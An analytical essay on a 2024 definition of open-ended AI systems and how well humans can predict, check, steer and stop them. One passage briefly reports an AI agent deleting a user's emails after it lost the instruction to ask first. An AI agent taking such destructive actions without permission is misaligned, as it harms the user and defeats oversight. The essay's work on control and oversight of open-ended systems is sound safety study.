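# Open-endedness defined by a surprised observer, and what it means for human oversight

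## What open-ended systems are and what overseeing them involves

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution is the standard example. It started from something like a single cell, has run for about four billion years, and shows no sign of stopping. Most search programs, by contrast, run for a few days and then converge on an answer or get stuck. Researchers have tried for more than three decades to write software that keeps going as evolution does, and some AI companies now describe that as their goal. Whoever runs such a system will also want to control it, but an influential 2024 definition makes surprise part of open-endedness, and a system that surprises people is harder to control.

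### From artificial life to AI

The term comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, trace the phrase "open-ended evolution" to two early modelers, Kristian Lindgren and Thomas Ray. In a chapter on synthetic life, Ray (1991) described starting from "hand-crafted organisms already capable of replication and open-ended evolution". He aimed to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of innovation roughly 500 million years ago that produced almost all the major animal groups.

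Ray's organisms were short computer programs in a system called Tierra. It began with a single program that could only copy itself, and the copies, including those with errors, competed for space in a shared memory. Parasites soon appeared. These programs were too short to copy themselves and ran a neighbor's copying code instead. Then came hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. Ray had designed neither. But Tierra eventually stopped producing new kinds of organism, whereas the biosphere has continued to. Russell Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) reduced the field's problem to asking what conditions let an evolutionary system keep producing novel forms, and noted that both Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich diversity at first and then petered out.

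Over time, the researchers moved from the term "open-ended evolution" to the broader "open-endedness", because processes with the same lasting productivity need not be biological, or even Darwinian. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) explains this and gives human technology, as recorded in patents, as one example.

Open-endedness has proved hard to measure. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed statistics for measuring it, and at least one artificial world, Geb, later passed the most demanding version of the test. Yet according to Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, anyone watching such worlds could see that they fell far short of nature. They suspected that part of the difficulty was that open-endedness depends on the observer's viewpoint. A bicycle that shifts gears is an innovation only where there are hills, and only to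 someone who wants to climb them. If so, a definition of open-endedness has to specify the observer.

### Why anyone would want such a system

An ordinary optimizer keeps whatever brings it closer to a stated goal and discards the rest. The argument against this method is that some steps towards a good result may look useless when judged by that result. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a precursor to wings. If it does not make the animal faster today, a search for speed discards it, so wings never develop.

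Stanley and Lehman built an algorithm, novelty search, that ignores the goal and favors any candidate whose behavior differs enough from behaviors already found. They tried it on simulated two-legged robots that initially could not walk. The search produced robots that could, and on average they walked significantly better than robots bred the conventional way, by selecting the best walkers.

A later system called POET trained a population of agents, each paired with a simulated environment that changed during training, and occasionally moved an agent from one environment to another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the agents solved environments that direct optimization could not. That claim is a little stronger than an experiment can support, because another optimizer might succeed where the one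 tested failed. Both this result and the earlier one also come from simulated bodies in simulated terrain. Still, the two cases support the idea that optimizing directly for a goal sometimes works less well than an indirect approach.

Open-endedness stayed at the margins of AI for years, partly because open-ended searches tend to drift into novelties that nobody cares about. Large language models changed that. They have learned from so much human writing that they can propose sensible variations on a program or text and roughly predict which ones a person would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, argued that these abilities put open-ended AI within reach, and that AI would have to be open-ended to outdo humans across a wide range of tasks.

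Companies are working on open-ended systems. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says it is building "open-ended, adaptive architectures" that improve themselves collectively. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Recursive describes its work as "an open-ended process of automated scientific discovery". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a working system that comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. It has an open-ended mode that works without a human-provided template. One manuscript from the system passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions.

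### An archive of programs

Suppose a system writes computer programs and never stops, adding one to an archive every day, often by modifying or combining earlier ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces a line of such systems back to the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. Nobody managed to build a practical Gödel machine. The recent Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof.

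An engineer reads the programs that arrive in the archive. Each program is an *artifact*, the general name for one output in such a sequence. Elsewhere, an artifact might be a proof, an aircraft design or a trained game-playing policy. The engineer is an *observer* as long as she only reads and forecasts. Her *prediction* is what she expects of a program she has not seen, given the ones she has. It can be a set of probabilities, such as a one-in-two chance that tomorrow's program sorts data and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it plays chess.

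*Loss* is the score for how badly the prediction turned out, and higher is worse. A common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the outcome, so the loss is one bit if she gave it an even chance and about ten bits if she gave it a chance in a thousand. She also chooses what to score. A program that sorts by an unfamiliar method may give her a high loss if she cares about methods, but the method adds no loss if she cares only about the job the program does.

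By the definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed, the archive is open-ended for this engineer if, however much of it she has read, there are always programs further ahead that are harder for her to predict. It must also be true that the more she reads, the better she predicts any given program still to come. They borrow a summary from the artificial life researcher Lisa Soros: "we'll be surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

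### Putting the observer in charge

Suppose the engineer is responsible for the system as well as curious about it. Can she oversee an archive that counts as open-ended only while it keeps surprising her?

Concern about controlling open-ended systems predates the 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" and asked whether anyone could constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Hughes and colleagues wrote that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", which leaves a human designer having to work out how to guide them. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt the 2024 definition and call such systems "intrinsically unpredictable".

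Judging by what overseers do day to day, overseeing a system doesn't seem to be the same as foreseeing its outputs, or to depend on foreseeing them. So an overseer's inability to foresee the outputs of an open-ended system doesn't by itself show that they cannot oversee it.

### Five things an overseer may do

The engineer may try to predict a program before it arrives, check it afterwards, approve programs in advance, steer the system toward some kinds of program and away from others, or stop it. An observer in the formal sense only predicts. The safety literature mentions most of the other activities, usually together. Sheth and colleagues, for example, discuss monitoring artifacts, filtering which ones feed the next round, steering exploration, and intervening when something looks unsafe. These activities are worth separating because they do not all require the same knowledge.

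Suppose the engineer is very bad at predicting what the system will produce, and she finds a sorting program in the archive that uses a method she has never seen and would have thought very unlikely. She can still check the program without knowing where the method came from. She runs it on a shuffled list and sees whether the output is in order and contains the same items. A thousand successful tests do not prove that the program will sort every list, and a proof would take more work, but she could do either without having predicted the program.

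The serious limit on checking is that some properties can't be tested yet. She can test today whether a program sorts correctly, but not whether it will lead to better programs next year or do no harm once people build on it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls this the verifier gap. The value of open-ended discovery takes a long time to become clear, and the means of judging the outcome are often missing when someone has to judge the candidate. Good prediction would not close that gap. She might predict confidently and correctly that tomorrow's program will be another file compressor, and still miss the security hole in it.

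*Approval in advance* depends much more on prediction. If the engineer must approve tomorrow's program based on what it will do, she has to predict its behavior, and she can't do that if the program will surprise her. A clean record so far is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Sheth and colleagues stress, artifacts that people judged safe at one stage may not represent the later, stranger ones. She can instead approve a set of conditions, such as letting any program run for one minute on a machine with no network connection. She can then give permission without guessing what the program will do, because her confidence rests on the machine, which exists today and which she can study. This approach is only as good as the isolation, and it doesn't cover anything that happens after somebody copies the program to another machine.

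*Steering* influences a system's tendencies. The engineer can decide which programs the system may build on, reward short ones, or withdraw an incentive that keeps filling the archive with junk. Ecoffet and colleagues liken the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives but does not specify which goods are produced. Their most encouraging evidence is that breeders can tame foxes within 30 generations by choosing which ones breed, without predicting how any particular cub will turn out. They also cite ecological interventions that went wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia wreaked havoc without affecting the problem they were supposed to solve.

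One difference between these cases is that the fox breeders looked at each generation before choosing the parents of the next, while nobody could control the toads' breeding this way once they were loose. So an overseer can probably steer a process without predicting individual outputs, provided she can check results and correct course as it runs. She still needs foresight when the first mistake would leave no chance to correct course.

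*Stopping* requires the least forecasting from her. A power switch works as well on an unexpected program as on a familiar one. But the switch has to exist, someone has to notice a reason to use it, and they have to use it before the damage is done. Sheth and colleagues describe a case in which the first condition wasn't met. An AI agent running on the OpenClaw software began to delete a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the software had dropped that instruction while compressing an overfull working memory, and the user could not halt the agent remotely. The paper uses the incident to illustrate how hard such systems are to predict, but it seems to illustrate the lack of a remote switch at least as well. Deleting email is not novel, and a working remote switch would have cut the episode short whether or not anyone had predicted it.

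Prediction still matters. An engineer with no idea what is coming does not know which tests to prepare, how strong to make the isolated machine, or how long she has before something irreversible happens. She can look at everything if the system produces one program a day, but at a thousand an hour she has to choose what to look at, which takes at least a rough expectation of where the trouble will be. Poor prediction therefore makes the other four tasks harder. Whether it can make any of them impossible depends on what exactly she is unable to predict, and the wording of the definition matters a good deal for that.

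## The definition by novelty and learnability, term by term

Hughes and colleagues set out their definition in a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The definition requires artifacts to be both novel to the observer and learnable. The paper gives both terms exact meanings, which differ from the everyday ones in ways that matter to an overseer.

### The two formulas

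The observer may predict by any method that uses the artifacts seen so far. Its loss is ℓ(t,T) when it predicts artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. Chance may affect what the system produces, so the definition compares expected losses, written with E. Hughes and colleagues note that in practice one could run identical copies of the system and average the losses over them.

The system has *novelty* if

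∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". "For every t" means that the engineer may stop reading her archive of programs anywhere, say after ten programs. "For every T > t" covers any program she has not read, say number 30. There must then be a later program, perhaps number 31 or number 4,000, on which her expected loss is higher. After that one there must be another that is harder still, and so on without end. The programs in between may be easy, even for long stretches, as long as a harder one eventually comes.

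Her knowledge stays fixed at ten programs throughout. Sheth and colleagues make this clearer by writing the observer's knowledge after t artifacts as M_t, which does not change as the target moves further away.

The system has *learnability* if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Learnability keeps the target artifact fixed while the observer reads more of the ones before it. For example, the engineer's expected loss on program 30 must be lower after she has read 20 programs than after ten, and lower still after 21. This formula has no "there is" in it, so every additional artifact has to help her predict every artifact still to come. The condition is severe because a single program that teaches her nothing about program 30 breaks it.

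Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a research lab. The artifacts are the lab's papers, and the observer is a student at another lab. Novelty means that later work is harder for the student to predict. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics far out of reach. Learnability means that reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones. This is part of the reason papers cite other papers.

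### Two televisions and an aircraft designer

Random noise on a television is unpredictable, but it isn't novel under the definition, which requires later frames to be harder for the viewer to predict than earlier ones. She gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely, and from then on her loss is high and level. Even before then, all the frames come from the same distribution, so if she makes the same prediction for frame 50 and frame 1,000, her expected loss on the two is equal. Sheth and colleagues give television noise as an example of the unintelligible artifacts that the definition excludes, but in the formal terms noise is excluded because it contains so little to understand.

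Now suppose that someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the television fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels are unrelated to the next one, so a longer viewing history doesn't help her predict it.

The third example from Hughes and colleagues keeps the system the same and changes the observer. The system designs one aircraft after another. The designs are new to a mouse, but it will never learn how aircraft fly, no matter how many it sees. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can analyze every design and may find nothing new in any of them. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and also learns from them, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

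Neither condition requires the artifacts to be good. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could keep generating novel and learnable policies without acquiring the information it needs to perform better. They propose a definition tied to reward instead. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means an overseer can't assume that a system labeled "open-ended" is making progress, let alone that it is safe.

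A system can also meet the definition without exploring thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues mention that other researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A person could study a long series of ever stronger Go programs and learn from every one without discovering a weakness they all share.

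### What the user has to choose

Applying the definition requires specifying what the artifacts are. For AlphaGo, Hughes and colleagues treat them as the successive versions of the player that training produces, not individual games or moves. For POET, the artifacts are pairs of an agent and its environment.

The user also has to choose the loss. Most informal accounts of open-endedness mention interestingness, but this definition doesn't. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the loss, so the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer decides to predict. The research student, for example, ignores a paper's font and attends to its method. Two engineers who score different features can therefore both be right even if they reach opposite verdicts on the same archive.

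The observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise she could ignore the artifacts, invent a sequence that she finds novel and learnable, and credit the system with it. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student judging a stack of papers by inventing a separate line of research instead of reading them.

The restriction is reasonable, but it is awkward for an overseer, who has to decide what she cares about before she knows what the system will make. If her loss covers only the security holes she has heard of, a new kind of harm may not affect it at all. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language-model agents, raises the general problem that most definitions require researchers to name the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

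Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended, with a time horizon τ, if the conditions hold for the times before τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if they hold on any timescale. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0. Its training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, with preference given to those at the edge of the agent's ability. The artifacts are snapshots of the agent, and the observer is a person trying to predict what it will be capable of. Hughes and colleagues put AdA's horizon at about one month, because novelty began to plateau after that. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and add that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly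 not be open-ended.

The one-month figure is an informed guess about an observer, based on limited evidence about the agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the paper that introduced AdA, compares models of different sizes and reports that gains had slowed for all of them, though DeepMind had not trained them to convergence. Bigger networks and agents with more tasks to draw on scored higher, which fits the explanation that Hughes and colleagues give. But these scores measure how well the agent did its tasks, not how well a person could predict its next abilities, and how fast an agent improves doesn't determine how surprising that improvement is.

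Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. For a long while the articles surprise her, and each helps her with later ones. Eventually her memory fills up and she starts to forget. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder again, so a longer history no longer means a lower loss, and learnability fails. A reader who stuck to elliptic curve cryptography would more likely come to understand every article on it, and then novelty would fail.

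On this view, human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress what they know into forms that their collective memory can hold. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI might have a much larger memory, and might keep judging its own output open-ended after people could no longer follow it. They argue that, for safety purposes, human observers have to take priority.

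### A version in bits and a looser version

Hughes and colleagues also state the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits and uses her history to keep the string short. Someone who has read a thousand sorting programs can describe the next one briefly, as a known method with one change. Novelty means that, for a fixed history, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string. Learnability means that a longer history shortens the string for any given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions of the definition are equivalent under suitable conditions.

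Their other variant addresses the severity of learnability, which they admit is "rather strict". In place of a lower expected loss every time, it requires only that a failure to improve be unlikely:

P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ

Here P is a probability and δ is a small number. Hughes and colleagues call this version weaker and more practical, and suggest loosening novelty in the same way. This version allows for an occasional unlucky draw but not for a useless artifact, because a program that duplicates yesterday's leaves the engineer's loss unchanged, and the formula counts that as a failure. Hughes and colleagues mention that δ could vary with t, t′ and T. That would probably help, since one could then expect little improvement from a single extra program and a good deal from a hundred.

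### The observer watches, the overseer acts

The formal observer may not intervene in the system, though neither formula includes this requirement. Hughes and colleagues state it when comparing their definition with an earlier one, where the corresponding condition is that individuals in an evolving population decide for themselves how to interact with their world. *TerraLingua* comes close to a pure example of observation without intervention. Its agents live without objectives set in advance, and an "AI anthropologist" afterwards interprets what they did.

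An engineer who deletes programs, or who chooses which ones the system may build on, is not an observer in this sense, because she partly determines the sequence she sees. Deleting every program that puzzles her may leave an archive that never surprises her, while favoring the puzzling ones may make the archive surprise her more than if she had left it alone. So a finding that the archive is or isn't open-ended without her intervention may not hold once she intervenes. The definition alone therefore doesn't imply that an open-ended system must keep surprising the person who controls it. Showing that would require a further argument about how her control affects the sequence.

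Hughes and colleagues call an observer a *proxy observer* if its feedback is used to improve the system, because it is then no longer outside the system. They recommend building one. For instance, a language model could judge which candidates a person would find new and interesting, and guide the system toward them on behalf of the true observer outside.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) give a worked example in *ROTATE*, although they say only "observer". They train an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, in games such as a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Training alternates between two steps. One generates a competent partner with whom the agent does badly compared with that partner's ideal teammate. The other trains the agent to do better with the partners generated so far. In the definition's terms, the partners are the artifacts, the agent is the observer,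 and the agent's shortfall, called regret, is the loss.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method satisfies both conditions, but their argument has gaps. They argue that novelty is guaranteed by construction because each new partner is trained to maximize the agent's regret. But each partner exploits the weaknesses of the latest agent, while novelty concerns an agent frozen at an early stage and much later partners. The agent from round five might perform well with the partner from round 30. For learnability, they cite rising scores with a separate set of test partners, which is indirect evidence about partners not yet generated. The agent is also inside the system, since its weaknesses determine which partner comes next. Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't settle whether a person watching the training would find it open-ended.

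The system can also include people. On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. It does not settle the models' open-ended potential, which would take larger and more varied experiments. In both versions the choosers are part of the system that makes the pictures, and an outsider can still ask whether that whole system is open-ended for her.

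The archive can be handled the same way. If we treat the engineer and the archive as one system and a colleague watches it, the definition applies with the colleague as the observer. But it has no term for an observer who, like the engineer, is predicting a process she partly controls.

### When people stop understanding

An overseer needs some understanding of what the system makes. Hughes and colleagues observe that as artifacts become more complex, people may lose the ability to give informed oversight. At that point the system may be unsafe, and it is also no longer open-ended for them, because it can no longer "educate" them, as the paper puts it. The same thing happens to an average Go player who follows AlphaZero through its training. The program's play is surprising at first, but later becomes so unusual that the player can't work out how to improve by studying it.

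A system is open-ended for people only while they can keep learning from it, and nothing in the definition ensures that they always can. If the programs in the archive go beyond what the engineer can learn from, the archive stops being open-ended for her, even though it keeps producing programs. An overseer who hears that a system is not open-ended should therefore ask why. The system may have become predictable, or she may have become unable to follow it, and the second is a reason for alarm. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system worth building has to help its human observers keep up with it.

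Tim Rocktäschel, who helped write the 2024 definition, co-founded Recursive and now has a commercial interest in how fast people can follow new knowledge. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or use. Recursive's announcement describes AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". By the 2024 definition, innovation that people could not keep up with would no longer be open-ended for them, even if it never stopped.

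### Is the definition subjective?

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition but note that it "introduces subjectivity", because different observers can judge the same system differently. Some earlier writers went further and doubted that anyone could judge open-endedness objectively. Hughes and colleagues give two replies.

One reply is that the claim becomes objective once somebody fixes the observer. An experiment can measure whether a system is open-ended for a particular group of people, with a particular loss, over a particular period, by testing how well those people predict it. This seems a good reply, and for oversight the dependence on an observer is an advantage, because the engineer needs to know whether the archive will surprise her and her colleagues, not some other observer.

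The other, more speculative reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on whether a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues suggest taking reasonable observers to be those whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. They leave open whether all such observers would agree, and even if they did, this would be of limited use to an overseer. No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and the mouse, the student and the average Go player matter as examples because they fall so far short of it. Ideal observers might also agree that a deterministic program with no outside input is not open-ended in any interesting way, because they would eventually predict it almost perfectly.

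### Fixed training data, and the systems since 2024

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that the foundation models of the time, large models trained on broad collections of data, were not open-ended. They reused the reasoning from the noisy television example. Developers train such a model on a fixed dataset, and the distribution of that data must be learnable because the model learned it. An observer who also learned it would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

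The conclusion holds only for an observer "who can model their training dataset", and no person can do that. Hughes and colleagues accepted that a model may look open-ended to people if the domain is broad enough, much as Wikipedia does. They expected a narrower domain to expose the models' limits and cited studies of planning, but those studies tested models that are now far out of date. They also saw two ways around their own argument. First, developers retrain models on new data, so the training distribution is not really fixed. Second, a model's output depends on its context, so it could in principle recombine ideas in an open-ended way with "some external measure of validity".

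Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 takes the second route. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a single coding agent that rewrites its own code. Versions that compile and can still edit code go into a growing archive, and later versions descend from them. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stay fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the procedure that generates improvements inside the editable program too, so an agent can change how it changes itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a software problem. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) gives an ordinary pretrained model a long-term memory and has it set its own tasks.

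In systems like these, later outputs depend on earlier ones and on what happened when the system tried them out. Someone who had mastered the training data couldn't predict from that data alone what the archive would contain a year later. So the 2024 argument doesn't apply to these systems, whatever its merits for a model on its own.

That removes an obstacle to calling them open-ended but does not show that they are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes systems such as Hyperagents as "fully open-ended" because their improvement procedure is itself editable. This looser use of the term describes how the code is organized, whereas the 2024 definition would require a named observer, a loss fixed in advance, and evidence of both novelty and learnability over some period. A program that can rewrite all of itself might still settle into small variations that any engineer could foresee. Sheth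 and colleagues are more cautious, writing that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed and treating recent autonomous agents as precursors. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* adds that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's implementation and instructions always limit the goals it can set itself.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* makes the most forceful argument about limits. It argues that today's systems, including those that use tools and carry out research, mostly search within a frame of existing concepts, programming languages and tests that people supplied. Open-ended innovation would require them to add to the frame, as someone once did by inventing the concept of number. This may be a good reason to doubt that such systems can innovate forever, but it doesn't show that they fail the 2024 definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human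 experts even though the rules of Go never change. A fixed frame can hold more surprises than a particular observer will ever get through. For an engineer with an ordinary memory and a few years to watch, whether the archive would run out of surprises in that time matters more than whether it ever would.

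## What the definition makes unpredictable, and what it leaves predictable

Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as unpredictable by design, and Sheth and colleagues call them intrinsically unpredictable. Whether they are right depends on what the two conditions imply about the observer's loss. The novelty condition guarantees that some later program will always be harder for the engineer to predict, but not by how much. Program 4,000 might be vastly harder for her to predict than program 30, or only slightly harder.

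### Three courses of lessons

An invented example with easy arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that each program in the archive uses every idea from the programs before it, plus one new idea. Call the ideas lessons. Program T draws on lessons 1 to T, and an engineer who has read t programs knows lessons 1 to t. Each lesson has a difficulty, d, which can be any positive number. Her loss on a program is the total difficulty of the lessons in it that she doesn't yet know:

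ℓ(t,T) = d(t+1) + d(t+2) + … + d(T)

Chance plays no part in this system, so her expected loss is simply her loss.

Any positive difficulties satisfy both conditions. If she stops reading, program T + 1 contains all the unknown lessons in program T and one more, so her loss on it is higher, as novelty requires. If she reads one more program before T arrives, one lesson drops out of the sum and her loss on program T falls, as learnability requires. So the archive is open-ended for her whatever the difficulties are. But what she can foresee varies enormously with them:

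| Course | Difficulty of lesson k | Loss on program 11 after reading 10 | Loss on program 110 after reading 10 | Loss on program 101 after reading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Shrinking | 1/(k(k−1)) | about 0.009 | about 0.09 | about 0.0001 |
| Growing | 2k−1 | 21 | 12,000 | 201 |

(The formula for the shrinking course starts at lesson 2. Lesson 1 can have any positive difficulty.)

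In the shrinking course, each difficulty equals 1/(k−1) − 1/k, so almost everything in the sum cancels and the loss is 1/t − 1/T. After ten programs, the engineer's loss is 1/10 − 1/T, which stays below 0.1 however far ahead she looks. If the loss is a logarithmic score in bits, 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 93 percent, so she assigns a higher probability than that to every program that later arrives. The archive still meets the definition, although it would be odd to call her surprised.

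In the growing course, the loss is T² − t², because the first n odd numbers add up to n². After ten programs, her loss on program 110 is 12,100 − 100, or 12,000. That is more than 100,000 times her loss on the same program in the shrinking course, but the definition classifies both archives the same way.

The definition of open-endedness therefore guarantees that a less predictable artifact always lies ahead, but it doesn't specify how much less predictable. Zhu and Van Roy propose a definition that sets a minimum rate, though for useful information instead of surprise. It requires the amount of information behind an agent's rewards to grow at least in proportion to time. A similar requirement on the total difficulty of the lessons would exclude the shrinking course and keep the other two.

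### The next program and the distant ones

Novelty is defined for an engineer who has stopped reading. Hughes and colleagues relate it to the economist George Shackle's idea of "potential surprise", which a person measures by asking how surprised she would be by an outcome if she still saw the world as she does now. An engineer who keeps reading never experiences that surprise in full, because she has read the previous 109 programs by the time program 110 arrives. The surprise she experiences each day is her loss on the next program, ℓ(t,t+1).

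Neither condition determines whether that loss rises or falls as she reads. Novelty compares her loss on two programs at the same point in her reading, while learnability compares her loss on a single program at two different points. Her loss today on tomorrow's program and her loss tomorrow on the next day's program differ in both the program and the point in her reading, so neither condition compares them directly. In the table, the next-program loss stays level in the steady course, falls almost to zero in the shrinking one and keeps rising in the growing one.

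The error in predicting the next program can even be zero. Suppose that program T uses only lessons 1 to T − 1, each of difficulty 1. An engineer who has read ten programs then knows every lesson in program 11, but 99 of the lessons in program 110 are still unknown to her. Both conditions hold, yet she predicts every program perfectly the day before it arrives. This extreme case requires an observer with limited ability to calculate, because someone who could work out each next program with certainty could, given enough time, work out all later programs one by one.

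POET, a standard example of open-endedness, has a mild version of this feature. Hughes and colleagues explain that its environments are learnable because each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to its present features. Many small changes can still add up to terrain that nobody would have predicted at the start. How far this reassures an overseer depends on what she is predicting, because a small mutation can have a large effect. For example, changing one character in a program may completely change what the program does.

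The growing course is the worrying case because the engineer falls further and further behind, even though she reads everything and each program teaches her something about all the later ones. Each new program is harder for her to predict than the last. Learnability allows this because it only requires her loss on a given program to fall as she reads more, not to become low. Hughes and colleagues treat the loss of human oversight as a point at which a system stops being learnable. But in the growing course, an overseer falls behind while the system remains learnable, so she can't use the definition to tell when she is losing oversight.

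### A random walk passes

A random walk also meets the definition, though few people would call it creative. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin and takes one step right for heads or left for tails. The artifacts are the walker's positions. To minimize her squared error, an observer should predict that the walker will be where he is now. Each toss adds 1 to her expected squared error, so her expected loss on position T after watching t steps is T − t. This loss rises as she looks further ahead, which makes the walk novel, and falls as she watches more steps, which makes it learnable.

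The loss is exactly the same as in the steady course of lessons, but here the observer learns only where the walker is and nothing about the next toss. Television noise does not meet the definition because each frame is independent of the earlier ones, but the walk does because every toss affects all the later positions.

Hughes and colleagues would probably reply that the loss should not count pure chance. They suggest that taking the expectation removes it in principle. That works for the television but not for the walk, because averaging the loss over any number of walkers gives T − t, which still grows with T. They also suggest subtracting an estimate of the irreducible noise from the loss in practice, which would help. For this they cite work on curious agents, programs that earn a reward for reaching situations they predict badly.

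Such agents can get stuck in front of anything random, since they never learn to predict it. The agent in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) predicted both what would come next and how much the outcome would vary by chance. Its reward was the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted variation. In one test, a network saw pairs of handwritten digits. After a 0, the same image appeared again, and after a 1, a random digit from 2 to 9 appeared. An ordinary curiosity reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but subtracting the predicted variation made the two kinds of pair equally rewarding.

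The same subtraction rules out the random walk if it covers all T − t steps. The variation due to chance over those steps is T − t, so subtracting it leaves a loss that is always zero, which satisfies neither condition. The method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues used estimates the noise only one step ahead. Subtracting only that noise would leave a loss of T − t − 1, and the walk would still satisfy both conditions.

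The reply seems right about the walk, but Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's novelty to mutation, which is partly random. An observer who subtracts from the history everything that nobody could have foreseen may therefore subtract much of what makes POET, or biological evolution, novel to her. She would need a rule for which chance events count as noise and which as invention. She would also need to tell chance from her own ignorance, since a pattern too subtle for her to detect looks like noise. In 2021, Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote that directly estimating how much of an error learning could remove was an unsolved problem for complex data.

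### Surprising theorems, certain proofs

An overseer rarely needs to foresee everything about an artifact. The observer chooses which features count toward the loss, so the same archive can keep surprising her on some features without ever surprising her on others.

For example, *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) describes a loop that invents and proves mathematical theorems. A language model proposes conjectures in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean rejects any conjecture it can prove immediately from known results. The model then has up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining conjecture, with Lean's error messages to help it. Only theorems whose proofs Lean accepts enter a library, which is given to the model when it makes its next conjectures and proofs.

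The researchers ran the loop 20 times from the same three definitions in topology, using neutral names so that the model couldn't just recall the literature. Each run produced 106 theorems on average. They were looking for one known result, that the intersection of two sets of a certain kind is also of that kind, and it appeared in five runs. Even someone who knew the starting point, the method and the target couldn't have said with confidence whether a given run would find it. It was still predictable that Lean would accept the proof of every theorem in the library.

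The observer may have a high loss if she scores the content of the theorems, but if she scores only whether Lean accepts the proofs, her loss is zero no matter how many theorems the loop produces. The library isn't open-ended under the second score, because novelty requires a loss that can rise. Nobody has shown that it would stay novel indefinitely under the first. There is some evidence that its contents are learnable, since the model re-proved 99 percent of the theorems when it could see the earlier ones, compared with 91 percent when it had only the definitions. But proving a given theorem is a different task from predicting which theorem will come next.

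The proofs are certain to pass because a fixed test checks each one before it enters the library. An overseer who knows a system's goal can sometimes predict a property of the result without such a test. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they could still expect it to win.

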